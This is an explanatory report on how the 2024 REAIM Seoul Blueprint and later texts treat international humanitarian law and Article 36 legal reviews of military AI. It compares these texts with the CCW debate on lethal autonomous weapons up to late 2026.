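# The 2024 REAIM Seoul Blueprint on humanitarian law and legal reviews of military AI

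## What the Seoul Blueprint says about humanitarian law

The Netherlands and South Korea jointly started Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series of international summits on how armed forces develop and use artificial intelligence. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore writes in *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (RSIS, 2025) that the two countries wanted to broaden a multilateral conversation that had concentrated on lethal autonomous weapons. The first summit met in The Hague in February 2023 and issued a short Call to Action. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) reported that about 2,000 delegates attended from governments, businesses, universities, think tanks and civil society.

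The second REAIM summit took place in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. South Korea's foreign and defence ministries organised it, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. Regional workshops in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and an online one for Europe and North America, had prepared for it earlier that year. The summit produced the Blueprint for Action, which has a preamble and 20 numbered paragraphs under three headings: peace and security, implementation, and future governance. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), called it a "declarative document" supported by 61 states. The label is accurate, because supporting states sign and ratify nothing and take on no legal obligation, and no institution checks what they do afterwards.

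### Three rules of humanitarian law

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which states have mandated to protect people affected by armed conflict, holds that IHL governs every means and method of warfare, including AI. The ICRC singles out three rules on the use of force. The definitions below follow Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*.

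- **Distinction.** Armed forces may direct attacks only at lawful military targets. Software may label a vehicle in drone footage as a troop carrier, but the officer who orders the strike has to judge whether it is in fact a civilian bus.
- **Proportionality.** An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A program can estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, and the commander must still weigh that number against what the strike would gain.
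- **Precautions in attack.** Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians, and planners must take all feasible steps to choose weapons and methods that minimise incidental harm. If a munitions-planning tool shows that a smaller warhead would do the job, the planner has to consider using it.

All three rules place obligations on people. The ICRC's April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* states that the humans who use a system must comply with the law and that the system cannot do so.

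### The clauses on law

The Seoul Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) names international humanitarian law (IHL) three times. The first is in the preamble, which calls for responsible use throughout a system's life cycle and "in compliance with applicable international law, in particular, international humanitarian law". The words "in particular" give IHL priority over other bodies of law, but the numbered paragraphs do not maintain that priority.

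Paragraph 2 suggests that AI may help armed forces comply with IHL, because better situational awareness, precision and accuracy "can enhance the implementation of international humanitarian law" and help to protect civilians. This is a forecast about technology and includes no call for action. The ICRC partly shares the hope, since software could track where civilians are or alert troops to an emblem that marks a protected site. But it also explains in its submission that the forecast may fail because data from before a conflict lose their value once the enemy changes tactics, and because people under stress tend to trust a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. Paragraph 3 of the Blueprint lists risks including design flaws, bias, misuse, escalation and arms races. It does not list breaches of IHL, and none of the numbered paragraphs mention IHL by name in connection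 with AI's dangers.

The central legal provision is paragraph 7, which says military AI "must be developed, deployed and used in accordance with international law". It names IHL, human rights law and the UN Charter as parts of that law, each to be observed "as applicable". "Must" is the strongest term available, and "developed" extends the requirement to the design stage. The paragraph does not specify whether the duty falls on the state, the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer.

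Paragraph 9(b) repeats the requirement and adds national law, so a domestic statute stricter than the treaties also counts. Among the multinational texts Liivoja compared, only NATO's principles make the same addition. He reads such clauses as making obedience to the law necessary but not sufficient for the responsible use of a technology.

Under paragraph 9(c), humans remain "responsible and accountable" for their use of AI and its effects, and cannot transfer responsibility or accountability to a machine. Liivoja points out that the drafters did not distinguish between the two terms. Accountability is the looser one, meaning that someone may have to explain and justify what they did. Responsibility in international law follows from the breach of an obligation, and it can fall on a state or, for war crimes, on an individual. Paragraph 9(c) mentions only "humans". It also does not address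 a problem with autonomous weapons that Yang (2025) raises in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain*. A war crime requires a guilty state of mind, and a machine's autonomy may obscure what the person behind it knew and intended. Prosecutors could therefore be unable to convict anyone, even if humans remain responsible in principle.

Paragraph 9(e) comes closest to addressing the decision to use force. It requires "appropriate human involvement" in development, deployment and use, with suitable "measures that relate to human judgement and control" for the use of force. This wording is weak, because measures can "relate to" control without ensuring it. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which hosted the next summit, later credited the Blueprint with "meaningful human control", a phrase that is not in the text. Paragraph 5 is firmer on nuclear weapons, calling it "especially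 crucial" to maintain human control and involvement. Liivoja doubts that phrases like "appropriate human involvement" clarify the law, but he also doubts that anyone could write a more precise rule that would fit every AI system. His own formula is that humans and states must exercise as much control and judgement as they need to meet their legal obligations.

### Invitations and commitments

The verbs weaken all these clauses. The lead-in before paragraph 1, "we invite all stakeholders", applies to the whole list, and the stakeholders include states, industry, academia and civil society. Each paragraph then opens with its own verb, so paragraph 7 invites stakeholders to affirm that AI applications must comply with international law. A government that endorses this has stated a view about the law but has not undertaken to do anything in particular. Paragraph 9 is an invitation to acknowledge,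 and paragraph 11, discussed in the next section, is an invitation to encourage legal review procedures.

The Blueprint uses "commit" in three places. Paragraph 16 commits states to cooperate on capacity-building, meaning help for countries with less expertise, and paragraph 20 commits them to continued dialogue. Paragraph 10 commits them "to engaging in further discussions and to promoting dialogue on developing measures" such as testing protocols, national oversight mechanisms and clear accountability frameworks. A state could keep all three commitments by attending meetings and sharing expertise. The successor text that REAIM (2026) issued in Spain still opens with an invitation, but its legal clause does address conduct, asking stakeholders to "uphold compliance" with the law.

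### What "applicable" leaves open

The word "applicable" or the phrase "as applicable" qualifies references to law in the preamble and in paragraphs 7 and 9(b). In part, this wording simply reflects the fact that different bodies of law govern different situations. IHL, for example, does not apply to a peacetime border patrol. Yang distinguishes the main branches: the UN Charter's ban on the use of force governs whether a state may fight at all, human rights law protects people in peacetime, IHL protects them during armed conflict, and the law of the sea applies to unmanned vessels.

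Not all lawyers draw the line between human rights law and IHL where Yang does. Liivoja cites court rulings, including a 2013 UK Supreme Court judgment, that a state may violate its own soldiers' right to life if inadequate equipment contributes to their deaths. On that view, human rights law applies to an army on operations and could cover an unreliable AI system that endangers its own crew. The phrase "as applicable" allows governments on either side of the question to endorse the same sentence.

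The phrase also accommodates differences in treaty membership. The fullest written version of the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Some military powers, including the United States, have not joined it, but they are still bound by customary law, which grows out of the consistent practice of states. The ICRC, for instance, traces the duty to choose the least harmful feasible means of attack both to Article 57 of the Protocol and to its own study of customary law. The exact wording that binds each state varies, however, and some duties in the treaty may not exist in custom. Paragraph 7 leaves each government with the obligations it already accepts.

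### A system that ranks targets

The Blueprint is broad in scope. Paragraph 4 lists applications that deserve particular policy attention: AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat operations, cyber operations, electronic warfare (contests over radar, radio and other signals) and information operations. The list is illustrative, and paragraph 7 refers to "AI applications" without any limit. Brianna Rosen, in Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024), reads the principles as covering even logistics software.

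The Blueprint's broad scope matters for decision-support systems, which inform attacks but do not fire weapons. Suppose a program combines satellite images, phone signals and social media posts to give a commander a ranked list of forty buildings to strike. A rule limited to weapons that select and engage targets by themselves would not cover this program, because a human chooses each building and gives each order. The Blueprint covers it because paragraph 4 names decision-support systems. Paragraph 7 requires that their use comply with IHL, and under paragraph 9(c) the commander cannot shift responsibility to the program.

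Before a commander strikes the first building on the list, IHL requires a person to determine that it is a military objective and that the expected civilian harm would not be excessive. The ICRC warns that someone who attacks solely on the basis of such a system's output has become a "human rubber stamp", and that the decision must draw on all the information reasonably available, including the ranking. Paragraph 9(f) of the Blueprint gives a little guidance, stating that relevant personnel "should be able to adequately understand, explain, trace and trust" the outputs. Liivoja notes that IHL does not require soldiers to have any particular technical knowledge, but he finds it hard to see how they could take constant care to spare civilians without understanding what a system can and cannot do.

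These provisions do not set a minimum time for checking a target or a tolerable error rate, and they do not ban accepting the target list wholesale. They leave unclear whether thirty seconds per building is "appropriate human involvement". REAIM's 2026 text goes somewhat further. It states that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and lists training and fatigue among the factors to consider.

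### What Seoul added to the Call to Action

In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*, South Korea's foreign minister presented the Blueprint as a "collective answer" to the 2023 Call to Action (Cho, 2024). The Call to Action had left much of the law unaddressed and did not mention IHL by name in any of its 25 paragraphs (REAIM, 2023).

| Subject | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint for Action, 2024 |
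|---|---|---|
| International law | Use "in full accordance with international legal obligations" | Development, deployment and use "in accordance with international law" |
| IHL by name | Absent | Preamble, paragraphs 2 and 7 |
| Responsibility | "We will work to ensure" that humans remain responsible for decisions | Humans remain responsible, and machines can never take their place |
| Human role | "Appropriate safeguards and human oversight" | "Appropriate human involvement", with measures on judgement and control over force |
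| Legal review | Absent | Paragraph 11 |

The Blueprint's most useful change from the Call to Action is that it names IHL, which brings in distinction, proportionality and precautions by reference. The earlier phrase, "international legal obligations", could mean anything a state has agreed to. But the Blueprint also replaces "We will work to ensure", a modest promise of effort, with a statement of principle. And it omits the Call to Action's link between oversight and "human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities", a phrase that describes the predicament of the commander with forty buildings.

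### Whether restating the law achieves anything

Sceptics can argue that the legal clauses only restate what states already knew. Rosen, writing for Carnegie Council, described the principles as the "lowest common denominator" of agreement and the affirmation of existing law as uncontroversial. Yang likewise finds no significant opposition to the view that existing international law applies to military AI, so a state that affirms paragraph 7 does not have to give up any claim it was making openly.

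IHL contains no explicit rule on military AI, as the ICRC acknowledges. The case for restating existing law is that a government could one day take the lack of a rule as permission, arguing that rules written for human gunners do not cover software. A state that has endorsed the Blueprint would find that argument very hard to make, whether about cyber tools, targeting software or missiles. In this sense, the states that accept the clauses agree that there is no legal vacuum. The ICRC therefore calls the reaffirmation of existing IHL a "starting point", on which states can build new rules or operational guidance where a particular use of AI requires them. Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, quoted by Rosen, defended the modest pace on practical grounds, saying that going "too fast, too soon" risked driving many countries away.

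The defence is sound, but it covers only the easier question of whether proportionality applies when a program has estimated the civilian deaths, which few governments dispute. Governments have yet to agree how far a commander may rely on the estimate, and the words "as applicable" and "appropriate" allow them to go on disagreeing. The principle that IHL applies also appears in a resolution on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea led through the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 24 December 2024.

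## The legal review clause and what a review involves

A legal review is a government's own check, before its forces use a new weapon, on whether that use would break the law. Paragraph 11 of REAIM's Seoul Blueprint has one clause on these reviews: "Encourage the development of effective legal review procedures". The same sentence also encourages confidence-building measures, risk reduction and the exchange of good practices among states.

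A government could easily satisfy this clause. It does not contain the word "weapons" or mention Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which makes reviews compulsory for most states. It encourages the development of procedures, so a government could act on it without reviewing anything. The only standard is "effective", which the Blueprint does not define. The clause contains no deadline or request for governments to report what they have done. Testing and evaluation are in a different paragraph, although lawyers who review an AI system depend on test results. Omitting "weapons" has one advantage, since the clause can extend to any military AI, including software that only gives advice. Harjani's commentary for RSIS nevertheless explains the clause by reference to Article 36, and a ministry setting up a procedure would have to start there too.

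### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that have joined the Protocol. When one of them studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare", it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The treaty does not define these terms. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) examines the resulting disagreements and what they mean for AI.

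The duty already applies when a state pays a university or a company to research a weapon, because this counts as studying one, though Buchan accepts that a review at that stage can be less intensive than later ones. Software built for the police needs a review once the government decides that it would be useful in war. A state that buys a weapon from abroad must also do its own review. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), the ICRC's handbook on the subject, warns that a buyer cannot simply rely on the manufacturer's view or on another state's evaluation.

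The ICRC's 2021 factsheet *Legal Review of New Weapons* describes two steps in a review. Reviewers first look for a specific ban on the weapon, such as those on biological weapons and anti-personnel mines. If they find none, they ask whether the weapon, in its normal or expected use, would comply with the rules that apply to all weapons. Those rules prohibit weapons that cause superfluous injury, do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment, or cannot be directed at a specific military objective. Reviewers do not have to consider every possible misuse.

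Reviewers apply other international law as well as IHL, because Article 36 refers to any rule of international law that binds the state. Buchan gives the example of AI surveillance in a crowded city during a war. Reviewers would have to work out whether the right to privacy applies outside the state's territory and whether combatants have it.

The Martens clause, which dates from 1899, is a more contested part of the law. It protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. The ICRC wants reviewers to consider these principles when no other rule applies. If the clause were a separate legal test, it could severely restrict machines that select human targets. Buchan finds that state practice does not support such a test, and he treats the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules.

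Article 36 does not say who should decide. Some countries have a committee from the defence ministry, the foreign ministry and the armed forces, while others leave the decision to one department or to a service's senior lawyer. The ICRC considers a permanent procedure, mandatory for all arms development and procurement, to be the minimum. Buchan reads the duty more loosely and would accept a review by an ad hoc committee, a single official or even a commander in the field, provided they had enough legal expertise. He doubts that a commander could review complex AI, because reviewers have to understand training processes and test results and consult the engineers. Buchan adds that a good record of telling combatants from civilians may be "more luck than judgement", since even the engineers cannot always explain why a neural network acts as it does.

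Reviewers can approve a weapon, stop it, demand changes, or attach conditions. Buchan suggests that conditions for AI could limit a system to defensive tasks, to stable and predictable environments, or to use under direct human control.

Governments seldom publish the results of legal reviews, for reasons of national security. A document listing the conditions in which a system misidentifies its targets would be useful to an enemy. But Buchan also finds that secrecy makes reviews uneven and raises doubts about whether states conduct them rigorously, or at all. Some governments now disclose their methods, and Australia issued a guide to its reviews in 2024. The ICRC encourages states to also share the substance of their results where feasible.

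### Who conducts reviews

Fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, according to the best available count. Buchan still used this figure in 2026, but it comes from *Keeping up with conflict*, a July 2019 article in The Strategist. Even if all of these countries were parties to the Protocol, they would make up only about a tenth of its members. A few more may conduct reviews in secret. The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the procedures of nine countries, based on a questionnaire: the United States, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Sweden and Norway.

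The United States is on that list although it has not joined the Protocol. It conducts reviews as a matter of policy and has said that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law. Israel is the only other state outside the Protocol that Buchan knows to conduct reviews. It praises them as the best way to ensure that its weapons are lawful but does not accept a duty to perform them.

The ICRC sees a second source of the obligation to review weapons in the Geneva Conventions, which require states to "ensure respect" for IHL. Buchan agrees that this duty requires a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but he thinks it is narrower than Article 36 because it does not apply to the study phase and covers only IHL.

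A national policy can also be narrower than the treaty. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems, but not means and methods of warfare more generally. However, for autonomous weapons covered by Directive 3000.09, it requires senior officials' approval in addition to the standard weapons review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), three senior officials must approve these systems before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these senior approvals in cases of urgent military need. The public learns little about individual cases. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the directive's review process for any particular weapon.

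### Three systems under review

A munition with a camera and a target-recognition model that nobody alters after it leaves the factory is plainly a weapon, and its software needs a review too. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, hold that a review of a missile system must consider the targeting sensor installed in it. The first review is due when a state studies or buys the munition.

Buchan argues that a change to a weapon requires a new review only if the change is material. Making an AI-enabled drone lighter to save fuel would not be material, but giving it a model that recognises a new class of target would be. The United Kingdom's stated policy is stricter and requires a further review after any change in a system's use or capability. Buchan also argues that a state must repeat the review when its legal obligations change, even if the weapon stays the same. A new treaty on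 autonomous weapons, for example, would change the obligations of the states that joined it.

A decision-support system, such as the program that ranks forty buildings, is harder to classify, but it may be a "means" of warfare. Buchan follows a common definition of "means" as equipment that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. He applies it to three systems that Israel has used in its war with Hamas. Lavender marks people as suspected militants, Gospel identifies buildings and other structures as targets, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. He concludes that all three need a review even though humans make the final decisions, but that software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not.

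On this view, whether a system needs review depends on its function, so a mapping tool would need its first review when an update allowed it to propose targets. Under the narrower US policy, a program that is not an integral part of a weapon system could go without legal review, and Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that are not weapons. Harjani also points out that reviewers may struggle in practice to say exactly what they are assessing, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a countable object like a missile.

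A developer might retrain a fielded model on images from the current war. The hardware and purpose would stay the same, but the system may recognise some targets better and start to mistake different civilian vehicles for military ones. The ICRC holds that weapons modified after an initial review fall within Article 36. Buchan again looks for a material change and rejects continuous review throughout a system's life, which Australia's defence department plans for autonomous weapons.

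Buchan's rule works well enough if the developer releases the retrained model as a new version, since engineers can compare it with the old one before troops receive it. It works badly for a model that keeps learning in the field, because many small changes can add up to a material one without any obvious point for a new review. The Australian approach is safer for such systems. The US directive partly meets the need by requiring new testing and evaluation when machine learning changes a system's operating state, but lawyers would still have to decide whether the new results undermine their earlier conclusion.

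### Why a review holds only for a stated use

A system can become far more dangerous to civilians without any change to its software. Suppose a classifier detects 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. It examines 1,000 vehicles near a front line, 50 of them military, and then 1,000 in a town, where only 10 are military.

| | Near the front | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 50 | 10 |
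| Civilian vehicles | 950 | 990 |
| Military vehicles flagged (95%) | 47.5 | 9.5 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged (2%) | 19 | 19.8 |
| Civilian share of all flagged vehicles | about 29% | about 68% |

Near the front, the classifier flags 66.5 vehicles on average, of which 19 are civilian. In the town, it flags 29.3, of which 19.8 are civilian, or more than two in three. The error rates are the same in both places, so the difference comes entirely from the mix of vehicles. A reviewer who knows only the two error rates cannot tell which result to expect. The real difference could be larger, because error rates may rise when a system is used in surroundings missing from its training data.

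Article 36 sets no error rate above which a weapon becomes unlawful, and the consequences of a false flag depend on the system. Analysts can remove many of the mistakes if they have the time and information to check each flagged vehicle, but a munition that attacks whatever it flags does so without that check. An approval based on the front-line figures would therefore be little evidence that the system is lawful to use in the town, and the reviewer should name the environment the approval covers.

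Buchan gives a similar example of an unmanned vehicle armed with a machine gun. The vehicle distinguishes accurately between combatants and civilians at low speed, on stable terrain and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. He proposes that the reviewer give commanders a checklist based on these limits. The commander must still judge distinction, proportionality and precautions for each attack, because a reviewer cannot know in advance who will be near the target.

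### From "encourage" to "conduct"

Two other non-binding texts deal with legal reviews. One is the US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* of 2023, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. The other is the Pathways to Action, which REAIM issued in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

| Text | Wording on legal reviews | What it leaves open |
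|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | States "should take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" | Whether a state chooses reviews or other steps |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | "Encourage the development" of review procedures | Whether a state ever uses the procedures |
| Pathways to Action, 2026 | "Conduct legal reviews" of AI-enabled weapons, means and methods | Whether a state outside Additional Protocol I has to change anything |

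The words "such as" weaken the Declaration's commitment to legal reviews. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), a commentary by two US defence officials, confirms that legal reviews are only one example of an appropriate step. Training in the law of armed conflict or a mechanism for reporting violations could also qualify. But the Declaration is firmer than the Blueprint on follow-up, because endorsing states say they "will" implement its measures and release appropriate information about how they do so. Its scope is also wide. Steene and Jenks explain that "military AI capabilities" include decision-support systems and even payroll software.

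Paragraph 16 of the Pathways to Action is the only one of the three clauses that tells states to carry out reviews. It uses the terms "weapons, means, and methods of warfare" from Article 36 without naming the article. It also omits the word "new", which could help to extend reviews to older equipment that gains an AI component. It is narrower than Seoul's clause in one respect, because the Blueprint did not limit legal reviews to weapons, means or methods. Under paragraph 16, a government that does not regard targeting software as a means of warfare could leave it out.

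Paragraph 16 also includes the qualifier that reviews are to be "consistent with applicable international legal obligations and relevant national laws and procedures". Parties to Additional Protocol I already had to conduct them. A state outside the Protocol could argue that no treaty obligation applies to it and that its existing national procedure is enough, however narrow. Like the clauses of the Blueprint, paragraph 16 is also formally an invitation. The word "conduct" therefore improves the description of what governments should do without adding to their legal obligations.

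Paragraph 23(a) proposes that states voluntarily share "approaches and methodologies for legal reviews" where national security allows. A ministry without a review procedure could then learn from one that has used its own for decades. The proposal does not cover the results of reviews, so outsiders still could not check whether a state had applied its method properly to a particular weapon.

### Guidance and resources

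In January 2025 Harjani argued that the Blueprint offered no guidance or resources for implementation. He wrote that this mattered especially for legal reviews, because few countries have the capacity to conduct them and Additional Protocol I does not explain how. He proposed working groups, each led by one of the summit's co-hosts, and financial contributions from endorsing states to expand the work of REAIM's expert commission. He also thought many governments would find it easier to pay for implementation in their own region than to fund a global body.

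The Pathways to Action partly answers the complaint about guidance. Paragraph 15 recommends linking each system to "defined use cases for which they have been tested and validated", the kind of limit needed in the vehicle example. Other paragraphs recommend regular updates to risk assessments, audit trails, and a national focal point such as a chief responsible AI officer. These measures would give reviewers better evidence. However, the document does not set out the steps of a review, or specify whether decision-support systems need one or when a retrained model needs another.

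Research institutes are producing more detailed guidance. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2026) lists a briefing on a SIPRI report about procurement, the phase in which states conduct legal reviews and specify how humans will interact with a system. It also lists a field manual from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research that pairs realistic scenarios for autonomous weapons with legal questions for states to work through. In September 2026, SIPRI brought officials and companies together for a project on how to consider IHL when designing military AI (SIPRI, 2026). The project has not yet produced its recommendations on turning legal commitments into standards and guidance for industry.

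The 2026 text leaves Harjani's criticism about resources largely unaddressed. It promotes capacity-building through regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts, but it includes no funding commitment and creates none of the working groups he proposed. A small defence ministry can copy another country's review method at little cost, but it must still find and pay lawyers who understand weapons law and engineers who can explain test results to them.

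## How the clauses compare with the debate on autonomous weapons

Before the Seoul summit, governments had spent ten years discussing humanitarian law and weapon reviews in talks on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject than military AI. These talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular arms, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties include China, Russia and the United States. Decisions require consensus, so any one party can block them.

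Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the parties held informal expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) from 2014 to 2016, under a 2013 mandate. LAWS are, roughly, weapons that select and engage targets without further human action. The parties then created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all of them, which agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019. Like the Blueprint, the principles are not legally binding. Two of them cover the same matters as the Blueprint's paragraphs 7 and 11.

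### The 2019 principles and the Blueprint

| | CCW guiding principles, 2019 | Seoul Blueprint, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Emerging technologies in the area of LAWS | All military uses of AI |
| Humanitarian law | Principle (a): IHL "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems" | Paragraph 7: AI must comply with international law, including IHL "as applicable" |
| Legal reviews | Principle (e): a "determination must be made" on whether a new weapon would be unlawful | Paragraph 11: "encourage the development" of review procedures |
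| Support | CCW parties, by consensus | 61 states, without China |

Principle (a) and paragraph 7 are close in meaning. "Fully" in principle (a) sounds firmer than "as applicable" in paragraph 7, but it cannot bind a state to a treaty the state has not joined. Paragraph 7 is broader because it also covers software that the CCW talks would not normally cover, such as the program that ranks forty buildings.

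The two texts differ more on legal reviews. Principle (e) follows Article 36 almost word for word, including the phrase "in some or all circumstances", so it calls for an actual review, which paragraph 11 does not.

Principle (e) also has a qualifier, "in accordance with States' obligations under international law". This allowed the United States to accept it without conceding that Article 36 binds countries outside Additional Protocol I. China and Russia, as parties to the Protocol, already had the duty. All three nevertheless joined a consensus on the word "must", while the Seoul text uses the weaker "encourage", although it did not need every military power's consent. The Blueprint's breadth may partly explain the difference, since a government can more easily accept a strict duty to review missiles than one to review all its military software.

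### Whether existing law is enough

The CCW's parties agree that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree on whether it is enough. The argument against new law has four steps:

1. IHL already applies to autonomous weapons.
2. Its general rules already prohibit the unacceptable ones, such as any weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective.
3. Each government can apply those rules itself, through its own legal reviews and its own methods of human control.
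4. A new ban would therefore add nothing against unlawful weapons, and it might keep armed forces from using lawful ones that would spare civilians.

Russia argued this case strongly in September 2026 at a meeting to prepare the CCW's next Review Conference. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate saw no convincing argument for further prohibitions or restrictions. He also expected LAWS to bring humanitarian advantages and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. A few days earlier, Türkiye had told the GGE that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, according to another United Nations transcript. The United States was less absolute and asked for more work on how existing rules apply. India wanted deliberations to continue and warned against stigmatising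 new technologies.

Austria, Panama, South Africa and Switzerland asked the same preparatory meeting for a mandate to negotiate. The UN Secretary-General also wants binding rules, and the ICRC (2026) published a working paper in August on what a binding instrument should contain. In *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Automated Decision Research counts more than 70 states that support the group's draft elements as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier. The organisation is the research arm of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

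Supporters of a treaty accept the first step. On the second, Austria's delegate argued that without more legal clarity a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. Suppose two governments buy the same munition, which circles over an area for up to an hour and attacks any vehicle it classifies as a tank. One approves it for ten minutes over open desert. The other approves the full hour over farmland with villages, assuming that commanders will take precautions. Both have applied the rule of distinction, and IHL has no fixed maximum for time or area.

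According to Digital Watch, the GGE's 2023 report had already recommended limits on the types of target and on the duration and scope of operations. A treaty could make such limits compulsory. One objection is that no single number would suit every setting, because a limit strict enough for farmland would make little sense against warships on the open sea. This is a good argument against a universal time limit, but a weaker one against requiring every state to set some limit for each mission.

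The third step depends on national reviews, and on these the critics have the better evidence. Governments judge their own weapons, mostly in secret, and few are known to conduct reviews at all. Defenders of existing law answer that states should improve their reviews, and the United States proposed voluntary exchanges on how each government carries out its IHL obligations. These exchanges could help a ministry that lacks a review method, but they would not show outsiders whether a government had approved a particular weapon for good reasons.

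A treaty on autonomous weapons would not by itself ensure that states conduct legal reviews either. Article 36 already requires these reviews, yet most of the states it binds are not known to comply, and a second treaty without inspections could have the same problem. A treaty would still change what reviewers assess, because they currently have no specific ban on autonomous weapons to apply.

Most proposals for new law have two tiers, with prohibitions on some systems and restrictions on the rest, whereas the fourth step rests on the assumption that new law would mean a sweeping ban. Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. A ship's defence against incoming missiles could remain lawful under such a scheme. The ban on targeting people is harder to reconcile with Russia's position, because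 the ban rests partly on an ethical objection to machines taking human lives. That objection would stand even if the machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

In 2023 the CCW's parties asked the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The last phrase left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or another political text. The group held 30 days of formal meetings over three years under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

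In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the elements affirm that IHL applies to LAWS and specify related prohibitions and regulations. They also require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and include measures on risk reduction and accountability. This requirement is firmer than the Blueprint's wording on human involvement. But Türkiye stated for the record that it did not read these references as setting a new legal standard or requiring constant human control over a weapon.

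Türkiye listed paragraph 37, on legal reviews, among several that use the word "must", which means the group kept the strict verb from 2019. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, agreed on the understanding that each state would conduct reviews "in accordance with its own obligations". On that reading, paragraph 37 adds no duty for a state that has none already. The reviews clause in REAIM's 2026 text has the same weakness.

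It had not been certain that the text would use the strict verb. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that a January draft drew criticism for presenting legal reviews as recommendations. In March, Stop Killer Robots objected in *Box IV* (2026) to an introductory phrase that described the measures in that part of the draft as "in addition to" states' legal obligations. Reviews are already a legal obligation for parties to the Protocol.

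The day before adoption, In den Bosch deleted another paragraph because of its verb. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked "watering down existing obligations". The objection to "should" could also be raised against Seoul's paragraph 11, because "encourage" is a permissive verb too.

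The CCW group did not settle how to review a weapon that changes after approval. France listed reviews of modified systems among the missing elements, and the United States wanted more time to work out when and how to conduct them. Neither the CCW text nor the Blueprint specifies when a retrained model needs a new review.

Paragraph 25 may have a larger effect on reviews than the GGE on LAWS intended. It characterises LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), had required a "functionally integrated" combination. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari argues that the new wording is looser. In a network of sensors, analysis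 software and launchers, a component might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can feed data into an attack, and Article 36 might then require a review of it.

If Sari is right, the boundary between the CCW's subject and the Blueprint's is less firm than it appears. The program that ranks forty buildings would fall outside the characterisation while a person chooses each target, but it could fall within it once the military connected the program to munitions able to act on the ranking alone. In den Bosch maintained that the old and new formulas mean the same thing. He also told delegates that the test is what a system is capable of doing, whatever its designers intended, which partly supports Sari's reading.

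Supporters of a treaty accepted the report with regret. Austria said that a few delegations had forced late deletions and fundamental changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the text did not fully reflect the progress made. Austria and Human Rights Watch still considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### The November Review Conference

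The CCW's parties had to decide in November 2026 what to do with the elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. An overwhelming majority of states wanted a mandate for such negotiations, according to the Guardian's reporting, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

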